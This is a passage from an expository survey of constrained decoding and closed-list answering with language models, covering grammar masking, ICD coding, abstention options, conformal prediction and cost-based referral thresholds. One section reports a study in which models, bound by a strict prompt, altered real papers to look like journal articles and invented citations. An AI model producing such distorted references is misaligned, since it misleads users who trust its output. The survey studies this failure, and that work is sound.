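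Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates c in advance. They let the model write 1,000 unrestricted answers for each grammar and recorded, at every token, whether the finished answer was valid. A small program then learned to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. While the model writes, the program adds the logarithm of its prediction to each allowed token's logit.

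On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM came four to five times closer to the exact odds than masking did, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The faster version took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM also improved on masking for three of the four database queries that Özgü and colleagues tried. They measured how close the results were to the model's own odds, not whether the answers were correct.

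Another approach is to train the model so that it rarely produces anything outside the allowed answers, leaving little for the mask to remove. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without labelled answers. Across three tasks and three model sizes, it raised the scores of masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points.

### Coding death certificates

A hospital or health ministry with many labelled records can train the model on the list directly. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama on 674,508 Portuguese death certificates, which used 3,644 ICD codes. The model wrote the description of the underlying cause of death, and a mask restricted it to descriptions in the ICD. For each certificate, the program drew ten answers and returned the one with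 the highest average log probability per token.

Writing under a mask was about as accurate as classification. It got 80.6% of 84,292 test certificates right, compared with 81.1% for the same model with a classification layer and between 80.6% and 80.8% for BERT, an encoder trained as a classifier. It also took much less training time than adding the classification layer, and the same model could list contributing causes of death too. But Coutinho and colleagues report no results for the same model without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

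A mask allows the model to write a new code but doesn't make it likely to. Certificates from the second half of 2021 contained 64 codes that had never appeared in training. The mask allowed the model to write their descriptions, but it got only one of the 71 certificates with such codes right. GENRE did much better on new articles, probably because their titles often repeated words from the text. A death certificate may describe a rare cause in different words from the ICD, and the model had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples to choose other codes.

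Coutinho and colleagues also tried a shorter list of 1,418 codes from an earlier study. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, but that figure apparently covers only the certificates whose correct code was on the list, which made up 96.2% of the test set. If so, the shorter list would get about 78.7% of all certificates right (81.8% of 96.2%), fewer than the full list did.

### Does a restricted format harm reasoning?

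Models often answer better when they reason in writing first, and a mask may prevent this. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for data with named fields. They scored nearly as well as with free text alone when they answered freely and a second step converted the answer to the required format.

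The results were different for classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems, when it had to answer in JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one. This result is at least as relevant to someone building a diagnosis coder as the decline in reasoning.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that works on structured output and so has an interest in the question, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. According to Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the reply argues that the drop for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and improper use of a language model to extract the answers. Castillo found this argument very compelling but still concluded that structured outputs can hurt performance.

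*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that restricting the output does harm. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a grammar allows only a finite set of answers and no reasoning, the model can solve fewer kinds of problems, however well the decoding works. They propose letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the parts that need it. This beat both fully restricted and unrestricted writing for every model they tested.

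Restricting the output matters when the answer requires several steps. A model that has to total a patient's risk points before choosing a category may need to write down the sum. Recognizing that "heart attack" means myocardial infarction probably doesn't require any written steps.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that would normally end the reply. The program then switches on the mask for the final answer. This adds fewer than 15 tokens, whereas converting the answer with a second model nearly doubles the number of tokens.

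### When masking can't lower accuracy

In October 2026, the same group argued that masking had taken the blame for something else. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking a final answer can't lower expected accuracy under three conditions:

- The prompt and the expected output format are the same with and without the mask.
- The reasoning before the answer is the same.
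- The mask allows the correct answer.

The proof is short. At step t of the correct answer, let Z_t be the total probability of all the tokens that the mask allows. Renormalizing divides the correct token's probability by Z_t, so over the whole answer

P(correct answer, masked) = P(correct answer, unmasked) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. It rises if the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step of that answer.

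The heart-failure example is consistent with the theorem, even though masking made the wrong answer ten times more likely. For the correct answer, "Acute on chronic right heart failure", Z₁ is 1 because the mask allows both openings, and Z₂ is 0.9. The formula gives 0.36 ÷ 0.9 = 0.40, which matches the table. Masking therefore raises accuracy from 36% to 40%, but it also raises the share of wrong valid choices from 6% to 60%. The theorem compares masking only with unrestricted output. Exact conditioning is much more accurate than masking in this example, returning the correct answer 86% of the time.

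The theorem also counts an invalid answer and a wrong valid choice as equally bad, although a lookup can catch only the invalid one.

Under these conditions, the mask also can't make a correct answer wrong with greedy decoding, which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their tests. If the correct token has the highest probability of all tokens, it also has the highest among the allowed ones, so the mask doesn't change the choice.

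They tested 11 open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from the others' reasoning. In matched comparisons on grade-school mathematics and two letter puzzles, masking never lowered a model's average score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the shorter puzzle, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. "Free reasoning" means the model reasoned in ordinary text and then gave its answer in JSON.

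| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, unmasked | Reasoning inside JSON, masked | Free reasoning, unmasked | Free reasoning, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |

The two lower-scoring models did far worse when they had to reason inside JSON, so the loss Tam and colleagues described is real. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the format requested in the prompt. The theorem doesn't cover a mask on the reasoning, because such a mask can change what the model writes before its answer.

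The unmasked scores of zero make this part of the comparison less informative, because masking could not have lowered them. Nguyen and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reasoned in ordinary text before giving the JSON, or if it wrapped correct JSON in formatting marks. A more lenient program could have read some of those answers. With such a program, forcing the reasoning into JSON might have lowered the score of a model that reasons well in ordinary text. The results with free reasoning avoid this problem, and they are stronger evidence for masking only the answer.

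Much of the gain there came from specifying the format of a valid answer. Requiring JSON alone left Llama 3 8B at 53.6%, and also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The mask forced a fourth letter, and the model wrote "oyaa". In other cases, the mask only removed spaces between the letters, which ordinary software could also do. These gains show that masking can fix slips in writing down an answer, but they are little evidence that it helps a model choose between I50.812 and I50.813, since a mask allows both.

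In another experiment, they prompted models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed almost nothing, because the models already used them. A mask that allowed only substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points in the four models tested. A designer should therefore put the allowed labels in the prompt whenever they fit.

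Which models benefit also depends on how closely the restriction fits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the restriction matches the intended program, it helps Gemma 2 2B more than the much larger Qwen2.5 32B.

### Choosing a function and filling it in

Software agents often have to choose a function from a list and then supply its arguments, the values the function needs. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on this, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The test used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with two to four possible functions.

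Qi compared free writing with a version that forced the model to use a listed function. When the model reached the function's name, the program scored every listed name as a whole, rather than masking tokens, and inserted the best one. This avoids the distortion described above. The model then wrote the arguments freely. Qi also varied how much the model could reason beforehand. All figures in the table are percentages of the 200 tasks.

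| Model and prior reasoning | Wrong listed function, free | Wrong listed function, forced | Fully correct, free | Fully correct, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.5 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| 7B, none | 16.0 | 9.5 | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| 1.5B, 32 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| 7B, 32 tokens | under 1 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 63.5 |

Forcing the model to choose a listed name made it impossible to invent a function. Without reasoning, however, the smaller model had invented a function in only 3% of tasks before this restriction, and it still chose the wrong listed function in 24.5% of tasks afterward. Allowing 32 tokens of reasoning improved the choice far more. For example, the model could work out that a question about a triangle's three sides called for Heron's formula, then pick the matching function.

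More reasoning wasn't better for these models. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model invented a function in 18% of tasks and chose the wrong function from the list in 28%. In one task about weather data, it called a function for photosynthesis. Forcing the model to choose a listed name helped most at this reasoning length, raising accuracy from 25.0% to 58.0%.

The larger model got 63.5% of tasks right with forced names and 32 tokens of reasoning. Qi also tried a prompt that made the model begin its reasoning by naming a function and its main arguments, with no restriction on what it wrote. With this prompt, the model got 83.0% right. The model always chose the correct function with both methods, so the whole difference came from the arguments, which were wrong or unreadable in 73 tasks with forced names and in 34 with the prompt.

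Qi's explanation is that inserting the name as fixed text, instead of letting the model write it, put the model in an unfamiliar situation. This can't be quite right, because a model's next-token probabilities depend on the tokens before them, not on who wrote them. More likely, the inserted text differed from what the model would have written, in its layout or in how it was split into tokens. This fits some of the failures, in which the model followed the inserted name with what looked like a new user message instead of arguments.

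Qi also checked whether repetition was a cause. In 46% of tasks, the larger model had already started writing its JSON during the 32 tokens of reasoning, so the program's insertion partly repeated it. But those tasks succeeded more often than the rest (66% compared with 62%), which suggests that the repetition wasn't the main problem.

With the prompt, the final answers contained no invented functions, but the prompt can't guarantee this. In the prompt's first step, the smaller model named a function that wasn't on the list in 0.5% of tasks, and the larger model did so in 1.5%. A designer could let the model name a function, check the name against the list, and force a choice from the list only if the check fails. That would rule out invented functions while leaving nearly all of the model's answers unchanged. The arguments would need separate checks, because a valid function name doesn't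 guarantee that the values passed to the function are right.

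## Letting the system answer "none of these"

Some inputs have no right answer on the list, such as the note about the patient with a healthy heart whose legs swelled after a long flight. Suppose a model writing freely would name some form of heart failure only 3% of the time, including "Other heart failure" 2.4% of the time (invented numbers). If the program considers only the ten heart-failure codes and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, "Other heart failure" gets 2.4 ÷ 3, or 80%. The system then reports heart failure with high confidence, even though the model gave it a very low probability.

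Commercial products behave similarly. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of text: TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Munot removed every correct choice from lists of software tools, encyclopedia passages and articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Most lists had about ten choices, so an even split would give each one about 10%. The models gave their top choice an average probability of 49% to 71% for passages and 74% to 87% for tools and articles. Jev and d1 never declined to answer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 46% of the lists that Munot filled with random choices, but rarely refused other lists. It gave no reason for its refusals.

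A designer can add "none of these" to the list, withhold answers whose probability is too low, or pass several plausible answers to a person.

### A listed option

Early language models seldom picked "none of the above" when they should have. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", so that it was correct whenever the original last option had been. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against it, and including 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

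In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in later models. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. On those 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models' accuracy fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points.

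Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. A bias against the option itself, like the one Kadavath and colleagues found, could also explain part of the drop. The test only measures how often models fail to pick "none" when it is correct. Because "none" was always correct, a model that picked it every time would have scored 100%.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested whether models fail in this way even when they can solve the problem. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with up to ten options, removed the correct option from each, and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Models lost one point for a wrong pick and none for abstaining. The last column of the table covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the full list.

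| Model | Correct with the full list | Wrong pick after removal | Wrong pick on questions it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Mathematics is probably a favorable case, because a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't on the list. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways.

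The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved. Adding that there might be no valid option lowered the rate to 9.1%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 points. This makes some sense, because a model that detects that the answer is missing should abstain at any penalty.

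Models almost never point out that the correct answer is missing without a hint such as a "None of the above" option. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the correct options from questions about videos. On one benchmark, each of the 11 models pointed out the problem unprompted at most 2.4% of the time. When the list included "None of the above", Qwen3-VL chose it 17.4% of the time. This rose to 48.2% when the prompt told the model to check each option against the video, but the average reply grew from about 8 tokens to 1,057, and accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

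A "none of the above" option works best when the wrong answers are obviously wrong. In Munot's tests, the decision models chose it for 93% to 100% of the lists of random choices. When the wrong passages came from the original question, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time. For human-rights cases in which no listed article had been violated, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time. Those cases also require difficult legal judgment, so the similarity of the options may not be the only reason for the low rate. Still, the result suggests that models will often fail to choose "none of the above" when the right code is missing from a list of similar diagnosis codes.

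### Listing the option or only allowing it

A designer can list "none of these" among the options or only permit it in the instructions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) compared these two approaches on questions about long passages, after removing the answers to 40% of the questions. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning. The table shows how often they answered when the answer was missing and how often they declined when it was present.

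| Model | Answered wrongly, option only permitted | Answered wrongly, option listed | Declined wrongly, option listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |

Listing "none of these" as an option reduced wrong answers for all 11 models tested, but asking several questions at once increased them. When the models had to match five questions to one shared list, and "none" was allowed but not listed, Qwen3-32B still chose an answer from the list for 99.3% of the questions whose correct answer was missing. A system that codes diagnoses should therefore probably handle each one in a separate prompt and include "none of these" in every list.

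Wrongly declined questions can be the larger problem if most lists contain the right answer. Kopanichuk and colleagues' ten-code lists did so for 93% of diagnoses. If Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates carried over to such lists, then out of 1,000 notes,

- 70 would have no correct code on the list, and the model would decline 63 of them and give a wrong code for 7;
- 930 would have a correct code on the list, and the model would decline 167 of them.

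Nearly three quarters of the 230 referrals would then be for notes whose correct code was on the list. Some of these referrals would still be useful, because the model might otherwise have picked the wrong code. But a designer who tests only lists with the correct code removed won't see the unnecessary referrals.

"None of these" can also mean different things. The search may have missed the code, the note may be too vague, or the patient may have no condition to code. Separate options for these cases would let the program run a wider search, send a question to the doctor, or close the task.

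### A confidence threshold

A program can also return the top answer only if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise refer the case to a person. This needs no change to the prompt, and the designer can move the threshold to change how many cases are referred. It works only if answers with higher probabilities are more often correct. The threshold is easiest to interpret if the probabilities are calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

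Some models come close to this on questions that have an answer. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a median calibration error of 2.8 percentage points for Jev across 22 datasets, although Jev was overconfident on 20 of them. By contrast, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, gave its top choice an average probability of 93.6% but was right only 72.8% of the time.

Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't help when the right answer isn't on the list. A probability rescaled over the list measures how much better one candidate fits than the others, assuming one of them is right. In Munot's tests, Jev's top choice still had an average probability of about 80% when every listed tool was wrong, so a 70% threshold would have let many of those answers through. A threshold can flag a close call between I50.812 and I50.813, but it can easily miss a list of wrong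 codes where one fits slightly better than the other nine.

Rescaled probabilities are also misleading when several answers are right. Munot asked the three decision models which passages help to answer "Who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?" The answer depends on both players' birth dates, but every model gave Rubin's passage more than 90% and Sharapova's less than 10%. Even with the best threshold for each dataset, the models returned exactly the right set of choices for only 34% to 64% of lists with several right answers.

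Asking a separate yes/no question about each candidate avoids the rescaling, since the model can reject all of them. But in eight of nine comparisons in Munot's tests, this made the exact set harder to recover. The probabilities of "yes" were off by 8 to 18 points on average, except in the lowest range, where most candidates were clearly wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should consult a person. The designer needs a tolerated error rate, α, and n labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on.

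1. For each labelled case, the program computes the score of the true answer, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. A high score means that the model considered the true answer unlikely.
2. The program sorts the n scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, the program returns every candidate whose score is at most q.

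With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, the program returns every candidate with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives I50.813 a probability of 0.55, I50.812 a probability of 0.30 and every other code 0.10 or less. The set contains those first two codes, and a human coder can choose between "acute on chronic" and "chronic" by checking the note for a recent change.

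The guarantee comes from counting ranks. The true answers for the 99 labelled cases and the new case give 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities raise q and make the sets larger.

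The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from the same stream of notes are exchangeable, but last year's notes may not be exchangeable with current ones if the hospital has since opened a new clinic or the coding rules have changed.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, which could be 97% for common diagnoses and 40% for rare ones. Coverage also varies with the labelled cases that the designer draws, typically by about three percentage points either way with 99 cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the guaranteed rate would hold for 99% of such draws.

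Even with a 90% guarantee, fewer than 90% of the automatic answers may be right, because the guarantee covers all the sets, including those with several codes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 notes get a single code and the other 500 get several. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right code. If all of those were single-code sets, 20% of the automatic answers would be wrong.

### Why a short list limits the guarantee

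No method can guarantee 95% coverage using lists that contain the right answer only 93% of the time. The problem appears in the calculation if the designer gives a right answer an infinite score when it is missing from the list. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. About seven of the 99 true codes are missing, so only about 92 scores are finite and q is infinite. Every code in the ICD would then qualify, including those the search discarded.

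Dropping the seven cases would make the calculation work, but the 95% would then apply only to notes whose code is on the list. Overall coverage would be about 0.95 × 0.93, or 88%.

A better remedy is to add "not on this list" as a candidate and mark it as the true answer for those seven cases. The sets can then contain the right answer 95% of the time, though in some of them that answer will be "not on this list", and a person will have to look elsewhere. If the model rarely gives that option much probability, q has to rise to include it, and many more sets will contain several candidates.

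### A robot that asks for help

Ren and colleagues built their system, KnowNo, around such an option. A language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's probability for each letter. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

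Many tasks take several steps, and each step changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each task as one case and used the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it. If that probability passes the threshold, the probabilities of the other correct steps do too.

The target in the kitchen tests was an 85% success rate. The robot asked for help in 67% of the scenarios and had the right plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a set level, had to ask in 81% of the scenarios to do equally well. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model that favored options D and E, KnowNo still reached the target in a test without the physical robot, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

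The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can do what the plan requires. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, even though it had the right plan for 87%.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the last of these assumptions. The system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A model then judges which outcome fits the instruction, and "none of the above" is also an option. If the conformal set contains only one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot lacks the skill and clarifying the instruction would not help, so it asks the person to take over the movement and later learns from the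 demonstration.

Other researchers have tried to reduce how often the robot asks for help or change what the guarantee covers. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer of its prediction sets require human help, then applies conformal prediction as before. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs whole tasks with the robot and sets the threshold for asking based on whether they succeed, so it accounts for failures in movement as well as planning.

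### Requirements that leave no way out

A strict prompt can cause a related problem even without a list. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was hard to satisfy because many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences. The prompt required every field to be filled in and allowed no explanation, so the models had no way to indicate that they couldn't name enough articles. Each row of the table covers 250 references.

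| Model and setting | Real, but not a journal article | Real, but altered to look like one | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models broke the rule far less often, but they altered about twice as many real papers to fit it. In one reference, a model moved the Autoformer paper from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up volume and page numbers. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented paper, because a search for the title finds a real paper.

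Niimi's description of this as a trade of honesty for compliance is incomplete. The references outside the table's three categories were apparently real journal articles, and for GPT-5.2 their share rose from about 12% to 65% with reasoning. Most of the drop in rule-breaking therefore came from finding suitable articles. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

These constraints were in the prompt, but the models wrote free text and had no list of articles to choose from, so the study isn't evidence that closed lists cause distortion. As with court cases, choosing from a database would have prevented the invented references. It would also have prevented the altered ones if the program had copied the details from there. Niimi recommends allowing "I don't know" or defining a fallback answer, but didn't test how much either would help.

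### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with a referral. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, R the cost of a referral, and p the probability that the system's answer is correct. Answering costs (1 − p) × W on average, so the system should answer when

p > 1 − R/W

In the earlier coding example, a wrong code led to 20 minutes of correspondence with an insurer. If a human coder takes two minutes to handle a referral, the threshold is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. This assumes the coder is always right. If the coder makes mistakes at a rate h, each referral also leads to an average of h × W minutes of correspondence, and the threshold falls to 1 − R/W − h. With h = 5%, it would be 85%.

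The probability p has to account for the chance that the right code is missing from the list. If the model is 95% sure of its choice among the listed codes, but such lists contain the right code only 93% of the time, p is about 88%. With a threshold of 90%, the system should refer the note.

Porcedda (2026) argues in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that a model's stated probability can also be wrong because it leaves out a hidden "uncertain" share. In one example, a wrong decision costs 100 and a referral costs 45, so the system acts only when the probability of being right is above 55%. When Jev must choose between "True" and "False", it rates a statement 63.2% likely to be true, so the system would act on it. The estimated shares are actually 40.0% true, 36.7% uncertain and 23.3% false, and dropping the uncertain share and rescaling gives 40.0 ÷ 63.3, or 63.2%. If the uncertain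 share could go either way, treating the statement as true could cost up to 60 on average and treating it as false up to 76.7, so the referral, at 45, is the safer choice.

Porcedda tested Jev on 365 questions whose exact probabilities were known. Jev's True/False choices were off by 23.6 points on average, compared with 8.2 points for its direct yes/no judgments. This is good evidence of the distortion, but the hidden share is an interpretation. Porcedda inferred it from a curve fitted to the same questions and accepts that it may not describe how Jev works.

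A designer can avoid relying on any such interpretation by trying several thresholds on labelled notes and adding up the time lost with each. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 notes, using invented results and the figures of 20 minutes and two minutes from above.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Referred | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 900 | 95 | 100 | 2,100 |
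| 80% | 750 | 45 | 250 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 600 | 22 | 400 | 1,240 |
| 97% | 400 | 10 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The same method can compare a threshold with conformal sets. If a set narrows the choice to two codes, a coder may need only one minute per referral instead of two, which would justify more referrals. The labelled notes need to include vague notes and notes with no correct code on the list, in about the proportions the hospital sees. If the designer leaves them out, the table won't include the wrong answers they cause, and the threshold that looks best will probably be too low.

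## What closed answers cannot say, and partial remedies

"None of these" lets a system decline, but every other answer must be one the designer foresaw. A doctor coding the note about long-standing right heart failure that got much worse within a week might add that the diagnosis is only suspected, that the patient also has a kidney problem, or that the word "worse" was the reason for choosing I50.813. The doctor might also ask when the swelling began. A system that can only pick one of ten codes can't express any of this, and a disease too new for the ICD has no code of its own.

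A designer can capture some of it with a form. The system might choose several codes, mark each as confirmed or suspected, and pick from a few stored questions. Storing every combination as a separate entry would soon become impractical, because if each of the ten codes can be absent, suspected or confirmed, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 combinations with at least one code. Separate fields avoid that problem, but each offers only the options the designer thought of, and explaining a choice properly usually takes free text.

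### Validity against breadth

Suppose a clinic could properly send 100 different replies to a common question (the numbers here are invented). One system stores 20 of them and nothing else. Another writes freely and can produce 110 different replies, of which 88 are proper. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, describe this kind of trade-off with two familiar measures. If T is the set of valid outputs and G is the set that the system can produce,

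precision = |T ∩ G| ÷ |G|

recall = |T ∩ G| ÷ |T|

The stored replies have 100% precision and 20% recall, compared with 80% precision and 88% recall for the free writer.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that in many cases a system that learns from examples can't achieve both consistency and breadth, however many examples it sees. In the paper's setting, the set of valid strings is infinite, and the learner knows only that this set is one of a list of candidates. The learner sees random valid strings and has to produce new ones. It is consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid, or anything it has already seen, shrinks to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one. A program that only ever writes "I am a language model" never hallucinates but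 has no breadth.

A toy example in which replies are positive whole numbers shows the difficulty. Under the broad rule, all of them are valid. Under narrow rule n, all even numbers are valid, but odd numbers are valid only up to n. Suppose the learner sees 12, 7, 3 and 20, which fit both the broad rule and narrow rule 7. It can safely write new even numbers forever, but then it will never write 9 or 11, which are valid if the broad rule is true. If it writes every odd number, it makes errors whenever a narrow rule is true. More examples can't rule out every narrow rule, because any finite set of examples that fits the broad rule also fits some narrow one.

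The proof is by contradiction. If a learner achieved both goals, the strings it could output, together with the examples, would match the valid set exactly. For a model that writes token by token, a program can check whether any given string is among its possible outputs, so one could use the learner to identify the true candidate set. Results from the 1960s to the 1980s show that no method can do this from valid examples alone for most interesting collections of candidate sets. Consistency alone is much easier to achieve. It is possible for any countable list of candidate sets, and the chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

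Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. In the toy version, a learner told that 9 is invalid can discard the broad rule at once. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a theoretical argument for training models on human feedback, which marks bad answers as well as good ones.

The trade-off also disappears when the valid answers form a finite, published list. A program can allow every ICD code and nothing else, which gives perfect precision and recall, but no such list exists for the letter explaining a diagnosis.

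Two papers from 2026 examine what a learner gains if it may keep making errors, as long as they are rare enough. Strauss and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes an invalid string only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes ten errors in its first 1,024 outputs and 20 in its first million or so. Its precision approaches 100% although the errors never stop. Allowing such errors helps most when the examples reveal only a small part of the valid set. Strauss and colleagues' guaranteed recall then approaches 100%, while the best known guarantee for a learner that must eventually stop making errors approaches zero.

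*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for every error rate there are collections that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. The paper also points out that a low error rate can be misleading when a system repeats itself. If the system keeps sending the same few correct replies, nearly all its messages may be right even though most of its distinct replies are wrong.

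### How far this is from a deployed system

The main limitation of this line of work, called generation in the limit, is that its theorems describe what happens as the number of examples grows forever, so they don't predict how many errors a particular model will make. They also assume that every example is valid, whereas real training text contains falsehoods. The breadth in the 2024 theorem is also far more than any product needs. A hospital needs a system that can write a good letter for each patient, even if it couldn't write every acceptable letter.

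The basic version has no prompt either, although Kalavasis and colleagues note that most of their results carry over to a version with prompts. Panigrahi and colleagues stress that the original model also differs in requiring errors to stop after a finite time, while even the most sophisticated language models still hallucinate.

So the theory gives a reason to doubt that more examples of good answers will, by themselves, produce a model whose output is both unrestricted and always valid, though it doesn't show that any given system must fabricate. The designs below therefore keep free text in only part of the system.

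### Writing first and matching afterwards

A model can write its answer freely, and a program can then find the nearest valid entry. This helps where models are bad at recalling identifiers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SNOMED CT, a very large catalogue of clinical terms with long numerical codes. Without search, between 18% and 54% of the codes they wrote were invalid. Abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCH and RDW, caused many of the errors. Most of the invalid codes would be easy to catch, because in most settings more than 99% of them had the wrong final digit, which serves as a checksum.

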